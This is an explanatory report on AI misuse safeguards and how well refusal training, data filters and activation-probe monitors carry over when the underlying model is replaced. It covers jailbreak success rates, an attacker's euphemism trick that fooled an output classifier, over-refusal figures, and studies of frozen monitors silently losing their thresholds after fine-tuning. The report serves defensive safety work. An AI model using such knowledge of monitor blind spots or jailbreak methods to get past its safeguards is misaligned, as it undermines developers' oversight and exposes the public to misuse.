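# Misuse safeguards inside and outside an AI model, and which of them survive a change of model

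## What are internal and external safeguards, and what is a model swap?

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI companies take to try to stop people from using their large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to do serious harm. The companies worry most about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Some safeguards are part of the model itself. The developer trains it to decline dangerous requests, or adds a small detector that checks the numbers the model computes while it runs. Others are separate from the model, such as filtering software, identity checks, and rules about who may use which functions.

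Developers replace their models often, and a safeguard that depends on the inside of one model may fail on the next, possibly without any visible sign, so it helps to sort safeguards by what they need from the model. An internal safeguard is either a change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) or a tool that reads its activations (the numbers the model computes for each piece of text). An external safeguard works on text, accounts or access and needs no information from inside the model. A model swap is the replacement of the model behind a service with a different one.

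### One harmful request, from login to later review

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for working code to break into a hospital's patient records. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can place checks anywhere along the request's path.

The service first applies account controls, which include identity checks, usage monitoring, rate limits (caps on how much one user may send) and bans. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor how accounts behave and vet users who want advanced capabilities. An access tier is the level of use that a developer permits to a vetted group. An account's standing can also affect later safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards around its GPT-6 Astra model, mentions a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI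 rates as higher risk, under which the model declines a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

The prompt then goes to an input classifier. This is a standalone classifier, a separate model that reads the prompt as ordinary text and labels or scores it for harm. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its Claude models may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals (a class that includes nerve agents). The two classifiers in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) instead label text under a written policy that the operator supplies with it.

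If the classifier lets the prompt through, the model receives it. The model may still decline a harmful request because of its refusal training, which changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate program. Attackers try to get past this training with jailbreaks, prompts written to make the model answer anyway, which is one reason developers add other layers.

An activation probe can check the model's activations while the model processes the prompt. A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on one model's activations, for example to flag harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that probes take little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway, and only the probe itself has to be run in addition.

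If the model answers, an output classifier checks the reply. Some replies look harmful only when read alongside the prompt. Anthropic describes attackers who got a model to use "food flavorings" to refer to chemical reagents, so the company's newer classifier checks the prompt and reply together.

The last check comes after the conversation, when the developer searches past activity for signs of abuse and acts against the account. OpenAI lists this as "offline detection and threat disruption".

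Not every service has all six checks, and the order varies. Anthropic runs a low-compute probe on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute, an arrangement called a cascade.

| Safeguard | What it needs from the model | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account check | Nothing | External |
| Input classifier | Nothing (it reads the user's text) | External |
| Refusal training | Its weights | Internal |
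| Activation probe | Its activations | Internal |
| Output classifier | Its text | External |
| Later review of the account | Nothing, or the text of past replies | External |

The input and output classifiers may be the same software, but the input classifier checks text written by users, and the output classifier checks text written by the model. A new model doesn't change how users write, at least not immediately, but it may well change how replies are written. In that case, the output classifier has to check text unlike the text its developer trained it on.

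Developers often divide the layers differently. OpenAI groups its activation classifiers with the classifiers that read text in a "system-level" stack, and reserves the model layer for refusals. This grouping makes sense for a team that runs the software, but it hides a difference that matters to anyone about to replace the model. Of the two kinds of classifier, only the activation classifiers depend on the old model.

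A developer can remove one layer of safeguards and keep another. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, covers several variants of one checkpoint (a saved state of a model). One variant ran without the system-level biological classifiers, another also lacked the model-level biological safeguards, and others had the full production set. Anthropic also sells one model in two forms. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it.

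### Activations, scores and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often thousands long, and the next layer computes a new list from it. These lists are called activations. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each number represents. Kramár and colleagues use the activations from a single layer in the middle of the model.

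Their simplest probe averages the lists over all tokens, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A standard function, σ, converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(w·x + b), where x is the averaged activation, w the learned weights and b the constant. The developer runs prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

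A toy model might have lists of only three numbers. If x = (2, 0, 1), w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −1, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

A score alone does nothing. The developer also has to pick a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Say that a probe scores nine requests:

- four harmful ones at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3
- five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1

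With the threshold at 0.5, the probe catches three of the four harmful requests, so its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 20%. A lower threshold can raise recall but also cause more false alarms. These matter on a busy service, where even a 1% false positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds on a separate set of examples and give the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

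AUC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, and it does not depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The nine requests make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85.

Now suppose that a change of model halves every score. The order of the nine requests stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.85. But the highest score is now 0.45, so with the threshold still at 0.5 the probe never raises an alarm and its recall is zero. Moving the threshold to 0.25 restores exactly the old recall and false positive rate. A report that gave only the AUC would show no change. This is a good reason to ask whether any figure about a safeguard depends on a threshold, and when somebody last set that threshold.

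### Three kinds of model swap

The mildest swap is an update of the same model. The developer may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or compress it, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model takes less compute to run. Both change the weights but usually not the number of layers or the length of the activation lists. A frozen probe, one trained on the old model and applied unchanged to the new one, will therefore still fit, but its scores may no longer be meaningful.

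A new generation from the same developer is a larger change. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a new frontier model and compares it with GPT-6 Astra throughout. The developer still has its training data, written policies and records of past attacks, but the activation lists may differ in length, and the numbers in them may represent different information. Outsiders often cannot tell from a release's name whether the developer trained the new version from scratch or continued from the old weights. Continuing from the old weights may technically be closer to an update.

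The third kind is a move to another developer's model or to one that the operator hosts itself. The operator loses the old model's refusal training and gets whatever refusal training the new model's developer provided. The safeguards it can build to replace the old training depend on its access to the new model. TecAdmin lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released in November 2026. All are closed, meaning that customers send text to the vendor's servers and cannot download the weights, so they cannot probe the model's activations. An operator that downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) can read every activation, but has to run every safeguard itself. Moving to such a model no longer means a large loss of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed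 the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Model swaps are sometimes forced because vendors retire old models. They can also happen within a single service. The Irish Times reported that Anthropic's Fable sends most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Any probe meant to cover those requests has to work on Opus 4.8 as well.

### What may carry over

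A safeguard can "survive" a model swap in four senses, and it is easy to claim one when the evidence supports another.

The trained component is what training produced. For a probe, that is the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the new toy model holds the same three numbers in a different order, so that x is (0, 1, 2) instead of (2, 0, 1). The old probe now computes 0 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and the score drops from 0.73 to 0.5 although the request is the same. The trained component of a standalone classifier is the classifier's own weights, which do not change when the model it guards is replaced.

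A developer makes a trained component from a recipe, meaning the data and policy behind it. Anthropic's constitution is one example. The developer can reuse a recipe after a model swap. A rule against helping with Schedule 1 chemicals makes just as much sense for the new model, and the developer can run the same labelled prompts through that model and train a new probe on the resulting activations.

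The threshold is a single number, so it is easy to copy and to overlook. In the example above, where the scores are halved, the trained component still ranks requests correctly, but the copied threshold is now in the wrong place.

The last component is the set of test results that showed the safeguard worked. Many of them come from red-teaming, in which paid or in-house testers try to defeat a safeguard. Each result describes one safeguard on one model at one time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds of testing to make sure its safeguards still covered them. OpenAI could reuse the list of attacks, but it had to produce new results for the new model.

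### How often models change

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts a new leader however small the rise in score, and says several of these periods would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant rises.

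Upgrading to a new model is a swap even if the model never tops an index, and most releases never do. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 from the same companies in the year up to then. OpenAI's list of releases has GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. A customer who always takes the newest version would have gone through two swaps in those eight weeks.

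Developers have some control over the pace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that new safety requirements slow its releases, and that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Outside testers still have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated configurations on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access.

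## What is left of safety training when the weights are replaced?

When a developer replaces a model's weights, the refusal training stored in them is lost. The developer can repeat the same training on the new model, but the evidence suggests that this often doesn't produce the same behaviour.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. The resulting base model declines harmful requests inconsistently. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes refusal training.

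Refusal training starts with a written policy. For the request about the hospital's patient records, the policy might allow the model to explain in general terms how break-ins happen but not to write working code for one. The developer then collects both requests that the policy allows and requests that it forbids, because a model trained only on refusals will refuse too much. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset.

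In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each request with a reply that follows the policy. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token of that reply a slightly higher probability. This trains the model to imitate good replies but gives it no examples of bad ones.

Developers therefore add a step with graded replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them (often another model with the policy in front of it), and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs instead, with a better and a worse reply to the same request. In one widely used version, direct preference optimisation or DPO, training tries to lower this number for each pair:

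−log σ( β [ log(p₊/r₊) − log(p₋/r₋) ] )

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the better and the worse reply, r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities it gave them before this step began, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. At the start p equals r, so the bracket is zero and the result is about 0.69. The result falls as the model favours the better reply more than it did at the start. All four probabilities come from the model being trained, not from the file of pairs, which is one reason to expect the same file to change two models differently.

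Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers now train that reasoning too. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to teach refusals to its two open-weight gpt-oss models. In this method, the developer gives a model the policy and a request and has it reason about which rule applies. The developer then keeps the examples that a grader rates highly, removes the policy text, and trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the reply. The new model therefore has to recall the rule from memory. If the policy changes, the developer has to train again, whereas an operator of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers can supply a different policy.

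### What the developer can reuse

| Product of refusal training | Where it exists | After a model swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy | A text file | Reusable |
| Example requests | A file | Reusable, with additions for new capabilities |
| Model replies and reasoning | A file | Reusable, including any mistakes in them |
| Grader | Its own weights, or a prompt for another model | Reusable, but needs checking on the new model's replies |
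| Changes to the trained model's weights | Only in that model | Lost if the new model starts from other weights |

The developer cannot also save the last item by subtracting the weights before training from the weights after it, because each number in that difference belongs to one particular weight. A new model with more layers or longer activation lists has no matching weight for it. If the new model has the same shape but comes from a separate pretraining run, the matching weights exist but have different functions.

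An update that continues from the old weights keeps the refusal training at first, but further training can unintentionally weaken it. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instructions, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.8% to 82.7%.

### Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining

Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the base model by running a filter over the pretraining text and dropping the documents it flags. The filter doesn't depend on the model, so the developer can reuse it for the next one. But the resulting gap in the model's knowledge is a property of its weights, so the developer has to reproduce it with a new training run.

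For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. Training the larger gpt-oss model then took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 processor-hours.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe such a filter in much more detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They aimed to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the model, and measured that knowledge with a public benchmark of related but harmless questions. The filter first checks each document for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, pass without further review. The others go to a small text classifier that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. This cascade is like the ones that guard live services, except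 that it screens training documents.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of documents there.

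The filtered models did about as well as chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, outperforming the post-training safeguards in the comparison by more than a factor of ten.

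The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. Nearly all the computation therefore goes into training, which a developer has to repeat for each new model.

A reused filter may protect a successor less well than it protected the original. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer the dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A successor that can search the web can find such passages, so the same filter would probably be less effective. There is also little public evidence on how commercial filters perform from one model to the next. O'Brien and colleagues note that no leading developer that mentions this kind of filtering gives precise details of what it removed or how it judged the result.

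Data filtering may work better in larger successor models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested ways to keep medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. It compared dropping whole documents with removing only the medical tokens, and both methods worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, a developer training on text without the medical tokens would need about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model's medical performance, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. These models are very small by current standards, so the trend may not continue unchanged at larger sizes.

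Token filtering does depend on the model in one way, since developers split text into tokens differently. Rathi and Radford had to redo their labels because the model that helped produce the labels split text differently from the models they were training. Filtering whole documents avoids this problem.

### The same recipe on a different model

Pretraining choices can also change the effect of later refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models in the same way to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model pretrained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model pretrained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that reuses its refusal data after changing its pretraining filter could therefore find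 that the same data works less well.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found an effect that is harder to notice. They made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion weights and finished each copy's pretraining on a different 500 million tokens. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal examples. At that point the models scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability, so a developer would have treated them as interchangeable.

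The researchers then ran the same DPO step on every copy, using a general-purpose set of preference pairs. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had last seen ordinary web pages, and by 24.0 in the copy that had last seen safety text, which included harmful scenarios with critiques of bad replies. Safety text placed earlier in pretraining didn't give this protection. The effect also appeared in a second family of models, but it nearly disappeared when the final batch was a tiny fraction of the text before it. It is therefore unclear how much the effect matters for a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens. The experiment does show that a refusal test run halfway through post-training can miss a difference that appears later.

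Differences between base models can be much larger. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models to decline questions that a picture doesn't contain enough information to answer. Those questions aren't misuse, but safety training uses the same methods. One DPO recipe produced refusal rates of 40.4% and 31.1% in two sizes of InternVL3, and 88.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Refusal rates varied much less with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, another preference method, ranging from 83.9% to 94.9%.

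Nguyen and colleagues tested harmful requests directly. They used three methods to train three base models to refuse: plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that got a harmful reply, and the second is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

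| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | With safety reasoning | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

The fairest comparison is down a column, where only the base model changes. Comparisons across columns are less even because ORPO needs pairs of replies, so its training set differed somewhat from the other two. After training with safety reasoning, Gemma refused almost none of the harmless prompts, while Llama refused more than two in five. With ORPO, over-refusal hardly varied between base models, but the share of successful jailbreaks ranged from 3.4% to 21.8%.

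The training method also affects how a model computes a refusal. For each trained model, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The difference at a given layer is called the refusal direction. In all three base models, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more like each other than like the direction from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts peaked partway through the layers under the first two methods but grew gradually through the whole network under reasoning-based training.

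The researchers then substituted activations in individual parts of each model to see which parts affected refusals most. In Llama, the most influential part after plain fine-tuning was an attention head, which moves information between tokens. After reasoning-based training, it was a block that processes each token separately. A developer that changes its training method between generations could therefore get a similar refusal rate from quite different internal mechanisms. The developer would need to recheck any tool built to read or edit refusals inside the old model.

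These are all small research models, trained once with fixed settings. A company that saw its new model refuse 43% of harmless requests that sound alarming would adjust the training recipe before release. There is also some evidence that reusing a recipe reproduces a good deal of a model's behaviour. OpenAI says that gpt-oss has a personality similar to that of the models in ChatGPT because it was trained with similar reinforcement learning. A recipe doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, but it is a useful place to start.

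### Refusal figures for successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes test results that show how refusals change between real releases. Its main test uses single messages to measure the share of harmful requests that got a harmless reply and the share of harmless requests that the model refused (over-refusal). Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* has the results on harmful requests for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Those for Opus 4.5, and the over-refusal figure for Opus 4.1, come from a commentary, *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*. The last two rows come from *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview.

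| Model | Harmful requests with a harmless reply | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The test changed along the way, so the steady rise and later fall in these scores may not reflect the models alone. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and eating disorders into separate tests, and merged two child-safety tests. By February 2026 Anthropic was also running experimental, harder refusal tests beside the standard ones. The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be due more to the questions than to the models.

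The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is sounder because both figures come from the same card. Mythos Preview, the newer model, gave a bad reply to 2.16% of harmful requests, about three times Opus 4.6's 0.73%. Almost all of the increase on Anthropic's standard test came from the new category, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Mythos Preview also refused far fewer harmless requests.

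Later cards also report mixed results. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, copied at *claude fable 5*, reports that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 5 still gave harmless replies at high rates and had some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

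Anthropic dealt with most of the self-harm problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its claude.ai service puts before every conversation, and left the training fix for later models. Developers can change refusals this way even after a model's release. A system prompt is a text file, so it is easy to reuse with a new model, but its effect depends on how well that model follows it. The fix also doesn't reach customers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface without that prompt.

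### Copying safety training from the old model

A developer can train the new model on the old model's replies to a large set of requests, instead of starting again from the policy. This is a form of distillation. The two models can differ in size and design because the replies are text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studies a well-known case in which DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama base models on 800,000 samples it had curated with its larger R1 model.

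A new model trained on the old model's replies can learn only from the requests in that data. If nobody asked the old model about some kind of attack, the data contains no refusals of it, and the new model may or may not generalise to refusing it. The new model also learns the old one's mistakes. For example, a developer distilling Mythos Preview would first have to find and remove its poor replies about illegal drugs.

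Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between the base models and their distilled or instruction-tuned successors, so it moved but didn't vanish. However, he didn't measure refusals, and a model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it.

Abu Shairah and colleagues tried something more direct, which was to take a safety direction from one model and write it into the weights of another. They compute the direction much as Nguyen and colleagues do, from the difference in average activations on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then change every weight matrix W that adds its output to the model's running activations:

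W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the safety direction scaled to length one, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the change. For an input z, the new matrix gives the old output plus α(w̄·z) times ŝ. The edit needs no further training, and for a typical input it pushes the activations slightly towards refusal.

The direction has to be as long as the new model's activation lists. Of the models available to the team, only Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B matched, so the team swapped directions between those two. On the hardest set of jailbreaks, attacks on the original 14B model succeeded 81.2% of the time. That fell to 43.9% with the model's own direction written in, and to 34.5% with the direction from the 32B model. The swap helped the 32B model only a little. Attacks on it succeeded 83.3% of the time at first, 72.6% with its own direction and 76.9% with the one from the 14B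 model. Scores on six standard tests of general ability stayed within about two points of the originals.

The researchers suggest that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety, but they do not establish the cause. The experiment also differs considerably from a real model swap. The two models belong to the same family and generation, and both already had refusal training, so the borrowed direction strengthened existing refusals. Even in the better case, a third of the attacks still worked.

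There is also little practical reason to reuse the old model's direction. Anyone who can edit the new model's weights can also run 50 pairs of prompts through it and compute a fresh direction. This takes about as little effort as reusing the old one, and the two models don't need to have the same width. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, a single pair of prompts was enough to raise refusals of harmful requests from 89.8% to 99.1%.

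## Does an activation probe keep working after the model under it is updated?

After a model is updated, an activation probe often still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, although fine-tuning can spoil this ranking. Its threshold for flagging prompts is less reliable. In tests on small open models, some probes kept almost the same AUC while their false alarms multiplied, and one caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. None of these updates changed the length of the activation lists. A frozen probe can't run on lists of a different length, so moving one to a model of a different size is a separate problem.

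### Which movements change the score

Before the σ function turns it into a number between 0 and 1, a linear probe's score is

score = w·x + b

The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, and w points straight out from it. The score is the distance of x from that boundary, multiplied by the length of w. If an update moves a prompt's activations from x to x + δ, the new score is

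w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The change in the score is therefore w·δ. Any part of the movement that is perpendicular to w has no effect.

The toy probe from earlier has w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −1, and gives x = (2, 0, 1) a score of 1. Suppose an update moves x by δ = (2, 1, 0), a distance of about 2.2. The score stays at 1 because w·δ = 1 − 1 = 0. If the update instead moves x a shorter distance of 1, but directly against w, the score falls by the length of w, which is 1.5. The new score is −0.5, so the probe now classifies x as harmless.

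In a real model, almost every direction is close to perpendicular to the probe's direction, w. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calculates that in 4,096 dimensions the absolute cosine between w and a random direction averages about 0.012. A random shift in the activations would therefore move them along w by only about 1% of its length.

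Training doesn't move activations at random, however. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. They then measured how far the average activation of harmless prompts had moved, with each coordinate in standard deviations. The general data moved it by 28.9, with a cosine of −0.001 to w, and the safety data moved it by 51.2, with a cosine of 0.041. Multiplying length by cosine gives a movement along w of about 0.04 for the general data and 2.1 for the safety data. The safety training had therefore pushed harmless prompts towards the harmful side, even though its overall movement was nearly perpendicular to w. At the worst layer, the probe's false positive rate rose to 21 times its target after safety training, compared with 1.6 times after general training.

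It also matters whether the prompts' scores change together. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 2, and two harmless ones score 1 and 0. If the update subtracts 2 from every score, the AUC stays at 1 but the threshold is now in the wrong place, as with the halving in the earlier example. If the four scores instead change by −2, +1, +1.5 and −1, the harmful prompts end up at 1 and 3 and the harmless ones at 2.5 and −1. One harmless prompt now outranks a harmful one, and the AUC falls to 0.75.

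An update can also rotate the direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. In the simplest case, where the probe's weight vector w initially lines up with that direction, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the gap between the two groups' scores by cos θ. A 30° rotation therefore leaves about 87% of the gap.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes under twelve common updates to two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe had one of four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, or distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound alarming, which Duan calls "refusal-compliance". Duan completed 2,520 test cells, each combining one model, task, update and layer with a probe trained on one of five random subsets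 of the prompts.

Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively few computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices beside them. An operator can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. In QLoRA, the developer trains the matrices on an already quantised model.

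| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
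| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning did more harm than compression, which was nearly harmless. Duan suggests that this is because quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve what the model computes. The difference between LoRA and QLoRA is harder to interpret because the QLoRA row covers only a safety fine-tune, whereas the LoRA rows also include fine-tunes for general instructions and for removing personal information.

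The 1,680 fine-tuning cells make the evidence look broader than it is, because they all come from seven updates applied to two models, and three of the seven are merged copies of three others. Probes failed in almost exactly the same cells under LoRA and merged LoRA, which at least shows that the change in the weights caused the failures, not the way the operator served the model.

The probe's task also mattered. Across all updates, including the harmless ones, the share of cells with a large drop was 57.1% for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 20.9% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. This sevenfold spread is partly due to counting a fixed AUC loss of 0.05 as a large drop. The refusal-compliance probes started at a median AUC of 0.993, so to lose that much they would have to misorder almost eight times as many pairs. The personal-information probes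 started at 0.848 and would have to misorder only a third more. But the personal-information probes also lost more of the gap between the two groups they separate. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the median losses shrink that gap by about 31% for personal information and 8% for refusal-compliance.

Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. In 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and the new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

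### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos studied heavier training and found much smaller losses. He trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and applied each probe unchanged to its model's DeepSeek-distilled successor and official chat version. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe because a process is a running program. He tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training.

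The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The angles in this table show how far that direction rotated in each successor model.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled successor: angle and AUC | Chat successor: angle and AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, 0.875 | 33.6°, 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, 0.897 | 24.2°, 0.925 |
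| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, 0.903 | 17.4°, 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, 0.942 | 17.1°, 0.938 |

Rotations of this size lowered the old probes' performance less than the angles alone predict. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model scored 0.930. If scores are bell-shaped, a 35° rotation would lower that to about 0.887, but the old probe scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of the gap that a new probe could find, while the angles alone predict 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to w, though Tsatsos calls this finding exploratory because it rests on four models.

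The successors were also easier to classify. New probes trained on them beat the base model's own probe in all eight cases. So the AUC in the table stayed steady because this small gain offset a small loss.

The angle was a poor guide. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts.

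On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the old probes' AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. This is weaker evidence that probes keep working after an update than it looks, because some of them weren't very good to start with. The Llama probe scored only 0.669 on these prompts with its own base model, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the prompt's spelling.

### A simulated collapse

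In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached the far more alarming conclusion that a small shift in a model's embeddings can reduce a classifier trained on them to chance. They trained toxicity classifiers on 10,000 online comments, using embeddings from two small Qwen models. Each embedding was the model's activations at a comment's last token, scaled to length 1. They then added artificial drift to the embeddings, without updating either model, and rescaled them to length 1. With noise of size 0.02, which they equate to a rotation of about 1°, AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50.

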